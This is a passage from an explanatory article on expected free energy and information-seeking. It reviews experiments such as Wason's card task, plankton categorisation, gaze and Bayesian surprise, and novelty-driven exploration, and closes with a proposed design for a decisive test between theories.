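| Bold, stays | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Bold, explores | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

For each animal, its usual behaviour has the lower expected free energy. Exploring provides 0.69 nats of information, but the sight of the food is also unpredictable, which adds the same 0.69 nats to the expected surprisal. If noise is negligible, the two always cancel, because sensations that depend only on behaviour and external events are exactly as informative as they are unpredictable. The formula can therefore describe both animals but cannot explain why they differ. To explain the difference, a biologist would have to look at their evolution, past experience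 or how their brains work.

Researchers who use expected free energy to predict behaviour first write down a generative model, including preferences, and then calculate what an agent with that model would do. In one simulation that Friston and colleagues describe, an arm makes movements that resemble handwriting because its model contains a series of points that attract the finger in turn. The equations for this sequence come from the study of predators and prey. The arm's real environment consists only of its joints, which obey Newton's laws. The researchers chose the model because it produces writing, and did not derive it from the arm's physics.

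### Can anyone test it?

Friston and colleagues say that the principle is not falsifiable as a mathematical statement, although it may be falsifiable where it refers to a specific class of real phenomena. Its proof can still contain errors, and Biehl and colleagues found one. A biologist can check whether a particular cell meets the principle's conditions, but if it doesn't, the principle doesn't apply to that cell and so isn't refuted.

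The theory of how brains carry out active inference is more open to empirical challenge. Kearney (2026), in *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, reports the criticism that its predictions differ too little from those of other theories, but considers it falsifiable and cites recent attempts to distinguish it from its rivals. Kearney also describes active inference as the mathematical counterpart of maximum calibre, a method for predicting how a system will move while assuming as little as possible beyond known constraints. The quality of those predictions depends on the constraints a researcher chooses, much as active inference depends on its generative model.

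Lindley's measure does not depend on this physics. It also sets a standard that a scientist can fail to meet. A scientist who habitually uses the test that is right 60% of the time, when the 80% test costs the same, expects to gain 0.011 bits instead of 0.105 and is making a mistake by that standard. Under the path formula, the habitual choice has the lowest expected free energy simply because it is the most probable. To criticise the habit using expected free energy, someone would have to specify what the scientist wants without inferring it from what the scientist usually does.

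## Experiments on how people and animals seek information, 1994 to 2026

Psychologists can test whether people follow Lindley's rule by letting them choose what to observe. Easy choices provide little evidence, because nearly every theory ranks a perfect test above a broken one. The useful experiments offer observations that different theories rank differently.

### Wason's four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced a famous task of this kind in 1966. Four cards show A, K, 2 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Only a vowel with an odd number can break the rule, so the logical answer is A and 7. In results from 1970, 4% of people gave this answer, 46% chose A and 2, and 33% chose only A.

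Many psychologists saw this as a failure of reasoning. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, argued that people treat the cards as experiments and favour those with the largest expected information gain. They compared the task to finding out whether eating tripe makes people sick, by questioning someone who ate tripe, someone who didn't, someone who feels sick or someone who feels well. Their model gives equal prior probability to two hypotheses, that everyone who eats tripe gets sick and that tripe makes no difference.

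The best choice depends on how common tripe-eating and sickness are. The table gives the expected gain when 10% of people eat tripe and 10% of the others feel sick anyway, and when both figures are 50%. Oaksford and Chater pooled results from 34 versions of Wason's task, with 845 participants in all, and the last column shows how often people chose the matching card.

| Person to question | Matching card | Expected gain if both are rare (bits) | Expected gain if both are common (bits) | People who chose the card |
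|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate tripe | A | 0.758 | 0.311 | 89% |
| Feels sick | 2 | 0.163 | 0.021 | 62% |
| Feels well | 7 | 0.052 | 0.311 | 25% |
| Didn't eat tripe | K | 0 | 0 | 16% |

When eating tripe and getting sick are both rare, a sick person is worth questioning, because the chance that they ate tripe is 53% if tripe causes sickness and 10% if it doesn't. Someone who feels well probably avoided tripe whether or not it causes sickness. When both are common, the logical choice is also the most informative. Oaksford and Chater therefore assume that people expect the things a rule mentions to be rare, and argue that everyday causes and effects usually are.

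The model's ranking of the cards depends in large part on the rarity assumption. The comparison with the pooled results used only those probabilities at which the 2 is more informative than the 7, so the model could not have ranked these two cards the other way.

Rules that contain "not" are a better test. In the rule "if there is an A, there is not a 2", the second half is no longer rare, because most cards are not a 2. The model then ranks the 2, which could break the rule, above the 7. In the studies that Oaksford and Chater analysed, an average of 14.8 participants chose the 2 and 4.7 chose the 7. Evans and Lynch had suggested a simpler explanation in 1973, that people pick the cards the rule names, but this doesn't explain why most people turn over the K and not the A when the rule begins "if there is not an A".

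In *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), Oaksford and Chater replied to critics of their model. According to the paper, Evans and Over thought the model used the wrong standard of rationality and could not reproduce two sets of results. Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic. Oaksford and Chater answered that an equivalent measure met the objection about rationality, and they modified the model to fit the disputed results.

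Part of the disagreement is over whether the rule applies to a larger pack or only to the four cards on the table. A participant who sees the cards as a sample from a larger pack, like the four people in the tripe example, has a reason to turn over the 2. If the rule applies only to the four cards, nothing on the back of the 2 could break it. In a later review, *Optimal data selection*, Oaksford and Chater compared a revised model with its competitors and concluded that some version of it was still the best account of the task.

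### Information or correct guesses?

Other measures could explain people's choices equally well. Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues (2010), in *Experience matters*, considered two alternatives to information gain. Probability gain is the expected improvement in the chance of a correct guess, which is the value of sample information for someone rewarded only for guessing correctly. Impact is the average size of the change in belief. They also considered a simple rule of maximising the chance of learning the answer for certain. Earlier experiments had not separated the three measures, so the researchers used a computer to search for problems in which two theories disagreed as strongly as possible.

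In their main experiment, 129 students learned to sort pictures of plankton into two species, one of which made up 70% of the specimens. Two features, such as the eye and the claw, helped tell the species apart. The students guessed the species, saw whether they were right, and continued until they had mastered the probabilities. The 113 who succeeded typically needed about 700 to 1,100 trials, depending on the condition. For the next 101 trials, the program hid both features and let the student look at only one before guessing.

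In the first condition, 24% of specimens of the rarer species had a distinctive form of feature F that never occurred in the common species. Seeing it proves that the specimen belongs to the rarer species, so looking at F raises the chance of a correct guess from 0.70 to 0.772. Feature G had a form that occurred in 57% of specimens of the common species and never in the rarer one. If that form is absent, the two species are almost exactly equally likely, but "common" is still the best guess, so looking at G does not improve the chance of being right. G nevertheless provides more information than F, 0.280 bits compared with 0.135.

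The next table shows how many people preferred F and which theories favoured each feature. Nelson and colleagues also gave the same probabilities as written percentages to the same students in a second task, and to 85 other people in an experiment.

| Condition | Favour F | Favour G | Preferred F after experience | Preferred F from written percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probability gain | Information gain, impact, certainty | 82% | 27% |
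| 2 | Probability gain | Information gain, impact, certainty | 82% | 30% |
| 3 | Probability gain, information gain, certainty | Impact | 96% | 65% |
| 4 | Probability gain, information gain, impact | Certainty | 97% | 58% |

After learning from experience, people clearly followed probability gain. In the first condition, the median student looked at F 97% of the time. When given written percentages, most people in the first two conditions preferred the more informative feature, while preferences in the other two conditions were too weak to distinguish from chance. A student's choice in one format did not predict their choice in the other.

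In a follow-up, students showed no clear preference for the more informative of two features that improved their guesses equally. Both features raised the chance of a correct guess from 0.50 to 0.75, but one provided 0.311 bits and the other 0.189. Only 12 of 22 students preferred the one that provided more information.

The training may have contributed to these results. The students had practised guessing correctly for hundreds of trials with both features visible, and in the first two conditions feature F alone determined the best guess. Nelson and colleagues recognised that some students could have passed by learning only about F, but found from the students' errors, interviews and further tests that they had learned combinations of features.

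The experiment counts against the idea that people simply maximise information, but it doesn't refute expected free energy. An agent that adds the information from a look to its preference for a correct guess would choose G if it preferred being right to being wrong by less than 1.4 units of log preference, and F if by more. Without a separate measure of how much the students cared about being right, either choice is consistent with expected free energy.

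### Surprise and gaze

In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, Itti and Baldi studied what draws people's eyes when they watch television. They defined the surprise of an event as the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the observer's posterior from the prior. This divergence is the information gained from one observed outcome, and Lindley's measure is its average over all possible outcomes, calculated before any is observed.

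Bayesian surprise also differs from surprisal, which measures only how improbable an event is. A negative result from the broken test has a surprisal of 2.32 bits but no Bayesian surprise, because the result doesn't depend on the truth. A screen of randomly coloured dots keeps producing improbable pictures, but a viewer soon learns what kind of screen it is and stops changing their beliefs.

Itti and Baldi recorded 10,192 rapid eye movements from eight people watching 50 clips of street scenes, television programmes and video games, with four viewers per clip. They compared the places people looked at with randomly chosen places, using six measures of how much each part of the picture should attract attention. Surprise separated the two sets best, scoring nearly 20% higher than saliency, which measures how much a place stands out, and 60% higher than the best measure based on still images.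 About 72% of eye movements went to places with above-average surprise, rising to 84% when all four viewers looked at the same place.

The prior and posterior in this calculation came from a computer model of simple features such as colour and motion, not from the viewers. The study shows that people look towards events that have just changed the model's probabilities, but not that they choose where to look by estimating in advance how much they will learn.

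In *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022) found that monkeys paid more attention to moderately surprising events than to very predictable or very surprising ones, even though they weren't rewarded for it. People, including infants, show the same pattern. This may be because a learner with limited capacity can't use information that is too unexpected.

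### Testing expected free energy

Schwartenbeck and colleagues simulated the behaviour that expected free energy predicts. Their artificial rat chose between a safe arm with a small reward and a risky arm with either a large reward or none. The log preferences were 2 for the small reward, 4 for the large one and −2 for none, so on rewards alone the risky arm was the better choice only if it gave the large reward more than two-thirds of the time. The rat did not know how often it did. When the true figure was 50%, the rat mostly tried the risky arm for about ten trials and then switched to the safe one, but it stayed with the risky arm when the figure was 75%.

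A rat that explored by choosing at random showed no such early preference for the unknown arm. The time course of exploration can therefore show whether an animal is curious or choosing at random. But it can't show that the animal minimizes expected free energy, because many simpler rules add a bonus for uncertain options that also shrinks as the animal learns.

Mirza, Adams and colleagues (2018) tested 22 people in *Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world*. Each participant saw a screen with four hidden squares and revealed a square's contents by looking at it. A bird next to a cat meant "flee", a bird next to some seed meant "feed", and a bird diagonally opposite the seed meant "wait". A correct answer earned two points and a wrong one lost four. Participants also lost a quarter of a point for the first look, half a point for the second, and so on.

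Mirza and colleagues fitted two models to the eye movements. One scored each look by expected free energy, and the other scored it by preferences alone, without epistemic value. They compared the models by log evidence, a measure of fit that penalises unnecessary flexibility. Log evidence was higher for the model with epistemic value in every participant, by about 888 in total, or 40 per person on average. Both models also needed a fixed habit for each person, most often looking in reading order or clockwise round the screen.

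The difference is large, but the losing model was severely limited. Both models planned only one look ahead, so the one without epistemic value could not account for how a look now would help it answer correctly later. Guessing immediately among three equally likely answers loses two points on average, whereas someone who can identify the scene in two looks loses 0.75 points by looking and then gains two. A person who cared only about points would therefore also look around if they planned far enough ahead, so the result rules out only a short-sighted pursuit of reward.

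In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested 25 people while recording electrical activity from their scalps. In each of 120 trials, the participant chose between a safe path that always gave six apples and a risky one that gave between zero and twelve. The risky path was randomly good or bad on each trial. On some trials, the participant could first give a ranger one apple to find out which it was.

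Participants nearly always paid. Zhang and colleagues compared an active inference model with two basic reinforcement learning models, which learn from rewards, using a score that penalises extra parameters. The active inference model fitted best. But neither reinforcement learning model had a bonus for exploring, and the active inference model had adjustable weights on its information terms, so the comparison did not test the theory's claim that a nat of information counts the same as a unit of log preference.

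Paying the ranger also made sense as a way to get more apples. The risky path gave an average of 9.6 apples on good trials and 2.4 on bad ones. Without the ranger's help, either path would average six. A participant who paid and then took the better path would average 7.8 apples, or 6.8 after the fee. Once people had learned roughly what the paths gave, planning for reward alone would also have led them to pay the ranger.

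When participants didn't know whether the risky path was good or bad, they chose the two paths about equally often. Zhang and colleagues' simulated agent had favoured the risky path early on because it offered more information. The participants may have had little curiosity, or a dislike of variable rewards may have cancelled it out.

The brain recordings have a similar problem. At the second choice, activity in the rostral middle frontal gyrus, part of the frontal lobe, varied with expected free energy. It also varied with expected reward, which is one of the terms in expected free energy, so a region whose activity varied only with reward would still tend to correlate with the whole formula. Activity in the same region correlated more weakly with the estimated value of learning about the paths. These correlations show that the model's quantities are related to brain activity, but they do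 not show that the brain adds them up.

### Novelty without information

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the clearest evidence against information gain as an explanation of curiosity. Participants searched a complex environment for places with monetary rewards. One part of it contained no rewards, and moves there had highly random results. An agent that seeks information should lose interest in that part once it has learned how random it is, whereas one that seeks unpredictable results never would.

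People kept returning to the random part. A model in which they sought novelty, meaning places they had rarely visited, explained their choices better than models in which they sought information or surprise. Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest that how strongly people sought novelty depended on how optimistic they were about finding a larger reward elsewhere.

An earlier study, *Novelty is not surprise*, also found that novelty explained exploration better than uncertainty or surprise did. People went towards unfamiliar places even when they knew exactly how to get there. But the result may depend on the task. The participants knew that a reward existed and had to find it, so visiting new places was a sensible way to search. The paper suggests that people who had to draw an accurate map might seek uncertainty instead.

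*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) uses an artificial agent to explain why novelty and information can lead to different behaviour. A common novelty bonus equals one divided by the square root of the number of times the agent has seen an observation. Over a long enough period, the agent earns more of this bonus by keeping a varied display running than by inspecting something informative about the world. For example, if a display shows four symbols at random, the bonus is still 0.1 per look after the agent has seen each symbol 100 times, whereas the expected information gain is zero from the start if the agent knows that the display is random.

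People may not all follow the same rule when they seek information. Paunov, L’Hôtellier and colleagues, in *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making*, describe earlier findings as mixed, with some people seeking uncertainty, some indifferent to it and some avoiding it. In their own experiment, people chose repeatedly between uncertain rewards, and uncertainty affected their choices in several ways. Averaging over such a group could make people appear to compromise between information and reward even if no individual did.

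### What a decisive test would need

The observations offered would have to distinguish information from rival measures. Suppose participants must guess whether the hypothesis with prior 0.9 is true, and can first choose one observation: the 80% test, a coin toss, or the alarm test, which never gives a false alarm but detects a false hypothesis only 10% of the time.

| Observation | Unpredictability of the result (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) | Gain in the chance of a correct guess |
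|---|---|---|---|
| 80% test | 0.827 | 0.105 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alarm | 0.081 | 0.034 | 0.010 |

Someone who seeks unpredictable results would choose the coin toss, someone who seeks information would choose the 80% test, and someone who plans for reward would choose the alarm. The participants should already be equally familiar with all three, so that novelty does not affect their choice. They also should not learn the truth after guessing, because they would then end up with the same total information about the hypothesis whatever they chose.

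An agent that minimises expected free energy and plans its guess should choose the 80% test when little is at stake and switch to the alarm when a correct guess is worth about 4.9 units of log preference more than a wrong one. Psychologists can't observe these units directly, but they can compare switching points across problems. In the first plankton problem, the agent switches at 1.4 units. If log preference is proportional to money, people should need a reward about 3.5 times as large to switch here as in the first plankton problem, whatever their confidence factor, as long as it is the same in both problems. A model with a freely adjustable weight on information predicts the same ratio, so the ratio can test whether people trade information against reward at a constant rate, but not whether that rate matches the standard theory.

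An experiment can distinguish information gain from an uncertainty bonus only if its options have different amounts of noise. If the noise were equal, the more uncertain option would always be the more informative one, and both theories would favour it. Suppose a person's uncertainty about the average reward of one option has a variance of 4, and each reward varies around that average with a variance of 16. For another option, both variances are 1. An uncertainty bonus favours the first option, but one try at it provides only 0.11 nats of information, compared with 0.35 for the second.

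Researchers should also have the competing models plan equally far ahead, and test each on choices not used to fit it. Total earnings are a poor basis for comparison. In simulations of three standard problems, *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) found that agents using expected free energy earned almost the same average rewards as agents that planned for reward, even where their success rates differed. A test on such problems would need to compare which observations people chose and when they stopped looking.
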